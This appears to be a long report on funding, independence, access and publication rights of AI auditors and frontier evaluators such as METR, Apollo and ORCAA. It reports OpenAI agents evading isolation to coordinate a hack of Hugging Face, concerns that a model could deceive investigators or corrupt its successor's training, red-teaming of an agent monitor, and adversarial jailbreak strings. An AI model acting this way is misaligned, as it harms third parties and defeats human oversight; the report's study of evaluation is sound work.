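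In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on giving the public more influence over AI. Audits are a small part of its scope, which also covers education, culture and work. In February 2026 it gave $2 million to the AI Now Institute, according to Longterm Wiki's *Funding Round*. AI Now studies the power of technology companies and mostly does policy research.

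### When nobody commissioned the audit

*Gender Shades* had no client in the usual sense. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ hadn't asked for the test. The darker-skinned women whom the products misclassified had the most to gain, but they hadn't asked or paid for it either. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the question and the standard themselves, and published the results for anyone to use.

This arrangement protects the findings, because no client can narrow the test or withhold the report. But nobody has agreed to act on the report or to pay for a second test a year later, and the people the auditors are trying to help can't correct them if they pick the wrong problem. By contrast, the legal nonprofit Foxglove has the workers it represents in court as its clients, and they can give their lawyers instructions or dismiss them.

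ORCAA's ethical matrix gives affected people some influence over an audit even when a company is paying, because they help list the possible harms. The company still decides whether to hold the audit.

### Donations and free tokens

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme housed at TED, the conference organisation. Its other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the UK's AI Security Institute and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to give the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks.

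Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, reports that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme at RAND, a policy research institute, and that Coefficient Giving had funded the programme. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main source of grants for nonprofit work on AI risk. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million from Coefficient in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The second grant is more than eleven times what Humanity AI gave AI Now.

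None of the foundations that fund the League is among the donors METR names, though METR says it has many others. The closest to a shared funder is Packard, which supports METR and belongs to Humanity AI alongside Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. Separate funding is probably one reason the two traditions have developed apart, since a foundation that paid for both could ask them to work together.

Besides refusing AI companies' money, METR turns down donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

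But METR does accept free tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI models read and write, and AI companies charge customers by the token, so free tokens are a free supply of the companies' main product. METR acknowledged in the appeal that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing free access as an example. Gyges argues that an organisation that refuses cash but accepts millions of dollars' worth of tokens isn't financially independent.

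The complaint is partly fair. An evaluator has to run a company's model to test it, and paying the normal price would make METR a large customer, which would hardly make it more independent. Free tokens for testing the donor's own model are therefore like the access a factory gives a safety inspector. But several companies also give METR free access for research unconnected with any evaluation. Those tokens are closer to a gift, because METR would have to buy them itself if a company took offence and stopped supplying them.

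Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn a fair wage, as they would in a mature industry, and says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. It also refuses other grants or investments from organisations whose systems it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

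When a developer pays an evaluator a fee, the arrangement resembles a company paying accountants to audit it. The fee is open and subject to rules, which may be healthier than an unpriced favour. But even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, the evaluator may worry that a harsh report will end its work for that company. Accountants face the same temptation, but the law requires their clients to hire an auditor, while a frontier developer can usually choose not to hire an evaluator.

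*OpenAI holt vier unabhängige Prüfer ins eigene Haus* (Dobler, 2026) reports that OpenAI engaged Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators in November 2026. Goodfire is a startup that studies the internal workings of models, and Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in it in 2025. An evaluator can therefore have a financial tie to a competitor of the company it is examining, which could in principle bias it towards harshness.

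### What an investigation costs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They planned it on an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, with 700 agents taking part in the attack.

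Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI didn't pay them, but *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile commentary on METR's work, reports that the company donated about $400,000 in credits for running its models.

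The credits were probably worth far more than the investigators' pay. METR was advertising a technical post in cyberforensics at the time for between $402,048 and $578,583 a year. If all three investigators earned that much and worked all six days at OpenAI, their pay for those 18 days of work would be between $29,000 and $42,000, assuming about 250 working days a year. Even if they spent five times as long preparing and writing up, their total pay would be at most about $250,000. This rough estimate suggests that an investigator without free credits would have needed at least twice the budget.

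Three people couldn't read 70,000 messages carefully in six days, so they used AI models to read them. One was an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and METR acknowledged in its report that its methods weren't robust against that model deceiving the investigators. This is a more serious problem than the value of OpenAI's donation, because the donation supplied the investigation's main tool as well as part of its budget. An evaluator with its own money could have used a competitor's model, although OpenAI might not have allowed another company's system to see the messages.

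Salaries are METR's other large expense. METR says it must hire people who might otherwise work at the AI companies, and that its ability to grow its team is the main limit on how much research it can publish. At the advertised pay, the $10 million from RAND would employ 17 to 25 such people for a year if none of it went to tokens or rent. A study of hiring bias like Vohra and Ravikiran's needs only two researchers and a modest amount of credit. Small grants can therefore fund bias audits, but an evaluator who wants to examine a whole company needs very rich donors or the company's help.

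### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared this to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has.

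METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated people at the audited firm would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

Gyges then traces the funding. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work. Coefficient also funded ARC, the nonprofit where METR began. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR, but admits that this can't be proved.

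The indirect financial link is the weakest part of the case, because a standard that ruled out such links would disqualify almost everyone. For example, the Mozilla Foundation has funded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Mozilla's browser business earns most of its revenue from Google, whose products accountability auditors test. Few people would conclude from this that Google controls the League.

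The personal ties are harder to dismiss. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who headed ARC when METR began there and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

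People in the field answer that AI research has always been a small community and that people from the companies are well placed to judge what a model can do. Both points are true, and they also explain the problem. Experience training large models can help an evaluator notice when a test result is misleading, but an evaluator with that experience probably has friends at the company.

Critics also object to METR's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most urgent problems, and donors connected with it have funded much of frontier evaluation. Friends at the companies might lead an evaluator to play down a danger, while donors who fear catastrophe might reward an evaluator for exaggerating it. These pressures may not cancel out, and a reader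 can't tell from a report which was stronger.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objects to the structure of the field more than to METR in particular. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had published a letter on how embedded evaluators should work. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected those companies. The paper also cites drug research, where a review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that industry-sponsored studies tend to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor.

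The comparison with drug trials is too strong for METR, because a drug company pays directly for the trial of its own product, though it fits Apollo's fees better. But Bak-Coleman's main point is about public trust, and it holds even if every evaluator is honest, because outsiders can't see an evaluator's motives and have to judge it by its connections.

### Rules about conflicts of interest

METR answers its critics mainly with its conflict-of-interest policy. METR asks staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people involved contributed to an assessment. They then consider whether a reasonable person outside METR who read those details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR tries to remove or reduce conflicts, and says its reports disclose any that remain.

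This is a sensible test, but METR's own staff decide what a reasonable outsider would think, and people are bad at seeing their friendships as strangers would. Bak-Coleman quotes the test and argues that the field as a whole fails it. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which would cost little and mean that METR no longer judged itself.

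The AI Evaluator Forum's shared standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that it leaves large gaps. The standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns part of them, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

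Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and sets up an evaluation group with funding from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he worries about losing both the job and future access if his report is critical.

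Evaluators could easily fill the employment and family gaps by disclosing job offers and close relatives just as they disclose shares. Disclosure would not remove their fear of losing access, which would remain as long as the company decided who gets in.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argues that companies should publish their evidence so that the field can develop standards, instead of leaving the public to rely on opaque judgements. She warns that talk of auditing and verifying is ahead of the science, since there are no settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk. If the evidence were public, an evaluator's friendships would matter much less, because other researchers could check the reasoning. The funding of name-swapping tests on public models rarely causes a dispute, because anyone can rerun them.

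Frontier evaluation is a long way from that. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers had to take METR's word for what that evidence meant. METR's independence matters most when readers can't check the evidence themselves.

Gyges's complaints about staff and authority don't depend on anyone's motives, and METR's policy can't resolve them. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. A bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, while an evaluator that annoys a company can lose its access. METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome to companies, including its conclusion that their agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Publishing them is some evidence that companies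 haven't captured METR, but it isn't evidence that METR could make a company change course.

### Large consultancies arrive

Large firms could solve the staffing problem. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that Accenture, one of the world's biggest consultancies, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, twenty times the RAND grant to METR.

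The conflicts of interest are large. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better, but said that neither yet exists for this purpose.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that the company looks for evaluators that hold no shares in the companies they evaluate and don't depend on them financially or operationally. It also named METR, Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, as evaluators.

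Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on what counts as dependence. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of the total. Accenture could afford to lose that far more easily than a small firm like Apollo. But Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and its own programmers use Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe would be awkward for both parts of the business.

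Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios that many evaluations look only at performance and neglect other properties, such as how much a model's answers vary with the wording of the prompt. Accountability auditors have the same worry about hiring models.

Commercial evaluation firms bring back the oldest problem in bias auditing, which is that the company being tested chooses and pays the auditor. Requiring every developer to pay into a common fund, and having an outside body use it to assign evaluators, would remove the most direct pressure. American accounting offers a partial model, since the board that inspects the auditors of listed companies is funded largely by compulsory fees on those companies. An AI fund would also have to cover the cost of tokens, or evaluators would still depend on the companies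 to provide them for free.

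## What may auditors see, and who decides what is published?

Pooled money would free evaluators from depending on a company's fees, but they would still need the company to give them access. Accountability auditors have mostly either tested products from outside without asking or worked under contract with the product's owner. Frontier evaluators began with short, confidential tests of models before release. Since the autumn of 2026, a few have become embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with some of the access of an employee.

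### Testing without permission

Uninvited auditors, such as Buolamwini and Gebru, can publish without the company's consent, but they see only what any customer sees, and the company can retaliate.

Auditors without permission to look inside a system have at times risked breaking computer access laws, as Inioluwa Deborah Raji told The Markup in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* American courts have since reduced that risk. In 2021, a year after the ruling in Sandvig's case, the Supreme Court decided that people allowed to use a computer system don't break the main anti-hacking law merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose.

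Companies can still obstruct audits by closing researchers' accounts. Facebook did this in 2021 to researchers at New York University who had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook cited a privacy order it had agreed with the Federal Trade Commission, but an official there replied that the order allowed good-faith research. The researchers lost access even though recording what consenting users see is one of the least intrusive ways to study a platform.

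Language models have made some uninvited audits safer for the auditor. The researchers who swapped names on résumés to test GPT-5.6 Terra sent requests much like an ordinary recruiter's, and a company is unlikely to ban a customer for that. But testing whether the same model will explain how to make a nerve agent requires asking it to, which looks like an attempt at misuse.

### A safe harbour for researchers

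Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues describe how AI companies' terms of service can deter safety research in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). The terms forbid users to coax harmful material out of a model. This rule is sensible against criminals, but researchers have to break it to test whether the safeguards work. The company can't see a user's motive, so it may suspend a researcher's account. Some researchers therefore avoid such work or keep quiet about what they find. Several companies run access programmes for researchers, but the companies decide who gets in.

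Longpre and colleagues asked the companies for two commitments. The legal commitment is a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Many technology companies already promise this to security researchers who look for ordinary software bugs, and the proposal would extend it to research on how models behave. The technical commitment would protect researchers' accounts. A company could let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance or, at the least, explain each suspension and hear appeals.

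Attackers could pose as researchers. This matters little for the legal promise, which depends on what people actually did, and the company could still sue anyone who caused harm. It matters more for accounts, because a company has to decide within minutes whether to cut off a suspicious user and can't judge good faith that fast, so it would help to have someone vouch for researchers beforehand.

Account closures may be the bigger of the two obstacles. In 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against exempting this kind of research from the law on breaking digital locks, partly because it thought the researchers' problems came mostly from the companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

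Even if every company adopted a safe harbour, a prosecutor could still bring a case against a researcher, because the promise binds only the company that makes it. Disclosure rules usually give the company time to repair a fault before the researcher publishes, and so a little control over timing. A protected researcher would also still see no more than a paying customer does.

### The HireVue audit

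A commissioned auditor can see more, but things can still go wrong afterwards, and ORCAA's work for HireVue is the best-known example. HireVue's software records job candidates as they answer set questions. Algorithms then score the answers for customers who want this, about a fifth of them at the time. *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 that this use of AI was unfair and deceptive. HireVue denied doing anything illegal and hired ORCAA the next year.

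In April and May 2020, ORCAA examined one use of one HireVue product, the use of its "pre-built" assessments to hire people early in their careers, including students on college campuses. The software scored candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving, based on their recorded answers and their performance in psychometric games, and then ranked them. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the software rejected the lowest-ranked, and a human reviewed the rest.

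The work had four steps, which ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) compares to an extended conversation:

1. ORCAA defined the use case with HireVue and read the company's documents.
2. It asked people with a stake in the system how it could fail them. They included HireVue's own teams, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates.
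3. It arranged their concerns in an ethical matrix and discussed with HireVue which ones could be dealbreakers.
4. It drew up lists of repairs for HireVue to make, after meeting the company's experts and reading about how they test the algorithms.

HireVue did its own bias testing. It calculated the impact ratio and checked whether the gap between groups was larger than chance would explain. If an assessment failed on both counts, HireVue wouldn't release it. If the evidence was partial or unclear, it advised clients not to use the assessment to reject people.

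Under this procedure, HireVue would have narrowly blocked the tool in the earlier example, which selects 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women. The ratio is 0.70, below the limit of 0.8. HireVue would have treated a ratio slightly below the limit as inconclusive if two other measures of the gap were reassuring, but here neither is. The odds ratio is 0.62, outside the company's range of 0.7 to 1.4, and Cohen's h is 0.207, just over its limit of 0.2. The usual test for chance gives a *z* of 2.06, just over the 1.96 needed at the 5% level. HireVue would also have warned clients about the tool that selected 30% of 10,000 men and 25% of 10,000 women, which passes the four-fifths rule, so on paper its procedure was stricter than the rule.

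The interviews raised issues that the ratio doesn't measure. HireVue sent about 5% of videos to human scorers because they contained too little for the algorithm to judge. Analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then had the algorithm score them, which closed the gap. ORCAA doesn't report whether those candidates then did better or worse than they had with human reviewers.

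HireVue was also studying whether accents affected scores. It had compared native speakers of English with other speakers, but had not compared regional accents. Before the audit, it had begun to drop its analysis of candidates' faces, which in most cases had contributed only about 0.25% of its models' predictive power.

ORCAA stated what it had left out. It didn't examine the custom assessments that HireVue builds for particular clients, which might predict sales or length of service. On accuracy, it considered only whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would give, not whether high scorers would do the job well. It accepted HireVue's word that the company had made the repairs. According to The Markup, ORCAA also didn't look at the code or the data used to train the algorithms. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said the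 company had set no limits on access and that ORCAA had chosen to concentrate on how the system affected people.

In January 2021 HireVue announced the results of ORCAA's audit in a press release, which quoted the finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Articles in *Fast Company*, *VentureBeat* and *MIT Technology Review* accused the company of misrepresenting a narrow audit, and many people called it a publicity stunt. Liz O'Sullivan, who had co-founded a firm that monitors algorithms for bias, said HireVue had turned ORCAA's thoughtful analysis into marketing and was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

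HireVue answered that it had made the report public and that the press release had specified the scenario. Zuloaga added that the company had been open to a broader audit, but that ORCAA had asked for a single use case and the two organizations had picked a representative one. But ORCAA wrote in the report that the case was not necessarily common or representative, and that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one because hard cases teach more.

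O'Neil told The Markup that she couldn't comment on the audit. Non-disclosure agreements almost always cover such audit reports, so the auditor, who is best placed to correct a client's account, often can't do so.

The critics were right about the press release, but HireVue quoted ORCAA accurately. The auditors had written a sentence that went further than their evidence, since they had relied on the company's tests and hadn't checked its repairs. They ended by praising HireVue for agreeing to an audit that no law required. ORCAA had reasons to be generous to a company that volunteered. O'Neil has said that companies' lawyers often turn her away because, if she found a problem the company couldn't fix, it could no longer claim ignorance.

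### How much access is enough?

ORCAA would probably not have learned much more from the code because, as Sandvig and colleagues argued in 2014, code seldom shows whether a program discriminates. It would have learned more from the candidates' scores by race and sex, because it could then have run the tests for bias itself.

The case for looking inside is stronger for large language models. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made it in 2024, in the joint paper on black-box access that Apollo Research helped to write. An auditor who can only send questions and read answers samples from an endless number of possible questions, and the dangerous ones may be rare. With the weights, the auditor can calculate how each small change to a question would alter the answer and search directly for questions that make the model fail. In 2023 other researchers did this with freely available models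 and found strings of nonsense characters that made the models answer dangerous requests. They probably would not have found these strings just by asking questions, and many of the strings also worked on commercial models whose weights were secret.

Access to the weights also lets an auditor fine-tune the model, which can show whether it has lost a dangerous ability or only learned to refuse. ARC couldn't do this with GPT-4. Auditors can also use the weights to partially check a model's stated reasons, which is useful because models can justify biased decisions in neutral-sounding terms, as the hiring models did.

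Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have what they called outside-the-box access: documents, training data, details of how the company built the system, and the results of its own tests. These help an auditor decide where to look. They argued that companies that fear theft of their models can let an auditor study the weights through a restricted connection or on the company's premises, without handing over a copy.

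The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an outside evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later methodically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A further objection is that methods for reading a model's internals are still immature, so an auditor might have the weights and learn little from them. Some audits also don't need the weights. *Gender Shades* measured how often three products mislabelled darker-skinned women without any access to the products' internals. Outputs on well-chosen examples can be enough to establish how often a system fails a group of people. White-box access is most useful when the auditor has to show that something is absent, such as a hidden goal or a concealed ability.

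Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release, but even complete access to a finished model may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that, besides the familiar problem of models recognising tests, a model used only by the company's staff could try to corrupt the training of its successor. The paper adds that this risk depends as much on the company's monitoring and habits as on the model. Apollo points to the Hugging Face attack, which arose much too early in development for any test of a finished model to catch.

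Apollo sells evaluations and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from this conclusion. But METR had made much the same argument about unreleased models in January 2025, and the Hugging Face incident is strong evidence for it.

### METR inside Anthropic

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture in September 2026, it said that an embedded evaluator, unlike others, could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and talk to staff. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

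On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They could use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't veto the publication of their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it kept the right to redact some sensitive details.

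Anthropic's reasons for not publishing everything are that some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as its use of computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information on the public's behalf and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

By then, METR was already assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company's data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 person-days, nearly eight times as many as the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent at OpenAI.

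METR's access was also unusual because METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It had the records without the models, whereas *Gender Shades* tested the companies' products without access to their records.

Access to private records gave METR information that outsiders could not have learned. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more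 informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR wrote at the top of its November 5 report that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR added a table of the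 important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR still published the analysis behind its estimate that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks had become 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

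So the published numbers are consistent with nearly any answer from hardly any acceleration to almost a tripling. The team's reasons for settling on a factor of two are partly in the redacted evidence. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. The public loses little when a redacted measurement is one that everyone would interpret the same way, but a second reader would help most with ambiguous evidence.

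Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If the danger is that AI research speeds up beyond anyone's control, there is a safety reason to withhold methods for speeding it up. But withholding them also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive decided a given redaction. Brinsa reports that METR recorded the argument without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

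A second evaluator with no ties to METR could reduce the problem without publishing the details, by reading the same evidence and writing its own conclusion. Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted material after a fixed time, since a training method that is valuable in November may be common knowledge a year later.

Anthropic seems to tolerate harsh verdicts. METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of the company's February risk report, again with some confidential material, and publicly concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It published two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one of the version it expected after Anthropic's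 corrections, and advised readers to use the first. A company that could veto publication might have preferred to release only the second.

Anthropic controls METR's access. It could decline individual requests for information during the assessment, though METR got more information than it had expected. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, which is one of Gyges's objections to relying on METR.

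### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI had let outside evaluators in for particular jobs before it made any general arrangement. Besides the six days on the Hugging Face attack, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR announced in October that the two had found several new vulnerabilities. It had done the same kind of work at Anthropic in March. Evaluators on visits like these investigate a specific question and then leave, so they can't see how the company behaves between visits.

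In November OpenAI began a pilot with four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems). Critics objected that the pilot was narrower than what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Such disputes are hard to settle because, as Stanciuc pointed out when Anthropic hired Accenture, there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Financial auditors can cite a rule that entitles them to a company's bank statements, while evaluators at OpenAI or Anthropic have only the company's promise and the wording of a contract.

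### Who can change or stop a report

The agreements differ most in what the company may do once the auditors have written something down.

| Work | What the auditors saw | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades* | Outputs of products on sale | Nothing |
| pymetrics | Source code, manuals, records of seven projects and full data from one | Take 30 days to fix problems; keep code, data and manuals out |
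| HireVue | Documents, and interviews about one use of one product | Release the report and choose what to quote from it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions of the model, with its unedited reasoning | Approve the text before publication |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Four companies' internal models, and confidential information about their use | Approve each confidential detail; withdraw without public notice |
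| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Decline requests; redact confidential details, but not hide that it had done so |

OpenAI's right to approve the text was the strongest of these powers, because a company that can withhold approval can delay a report or stop it. The right to redact is weaker, especially if the evaluator may disclose that the company used it. The arrangement for the *Frontier Risk Report* falls between the two. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what confidential information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. Because METR also avoided comparing the companies, a reader can't tell whose redactions mattered most.

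An accountability auditor would have rejected some of these terms. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing firm Parity, told The Markup that she had declined audits when companies demanded to review them before public release. METR routinely accepts such reviews. Chowdhury could refuse because a hiring tool or a face classifier is usually on the market, so others can test it from outside even if its maker rejects her terms. METR cannot test a model that only Anthropic's staff can use unless Anthropic agrees.

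## What does the law require, and do companies act on findings?

A company that gives only its own staff access to a model can refuse an audit unless a law requires one. New York City passed such a law for hiring software in 2021, the European Union for large online platforms in 2022, and Illinois for frontier developers in 2026. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so the older laws are the best evidence of what compulsory audits achieve. Under all three laws, the company chooses and pays its auditor.

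### Hiring tools in New York City

Local Law 144 prohibits employers in New York City from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The combinations matter because a tool can pass the four-fifths rule on sex and race separately and still fail it for Black women.

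Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor finds the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, then divides each share by the highest one. This ratio is easy to calculate, but it can hide a gap among the top applicants, the ones an employer hires.

Suppose that two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and that one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of that group and 46% of the other score above the combined median, so the published ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it interviews 11.7% of the first group and 8.3% of the second, and the ratio is 0.70. The published ratio would then meet the four-fifths rule, but the employer's actual selections would not. pymetrics tested its models at two cut-offs because the ratio can change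 with the cut-off.

The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. It must also give applicants ten business days' notice that it will use such a tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected applicant who sues under ordinary discrimination law.

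The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, requiring the tool's output to be the only factor, to count for more than any other factor, or to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as the interview can decide that it is exempt without having to tell anyone.

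### Online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of them must pay for a yearly independent audit that checks whether it meets those duties.

One duty of platforms is to assess the risks that their own systems create. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, describe four kinds of risk: the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to democratic processes, and harm to other interests such as public health. Discrimination by a ranking algorithm could count as harm to fundamental rights, so these audits cover some of what accountability auditors care about, along with much else.

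The auditor has a right of access to the platform's data and premises, which neither Sandvig's fake accounts nor ORCAA's interviews could provide. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to report how it will make them or justify refusing. The platform later publishes the audit report and its response, without the confidential parts. New York does not require companies to respond to audit findings in this way.

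Article 37 also sets stricter conflict-of-interest rules than most algorithm audits follow. An auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the year before or the year after it, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

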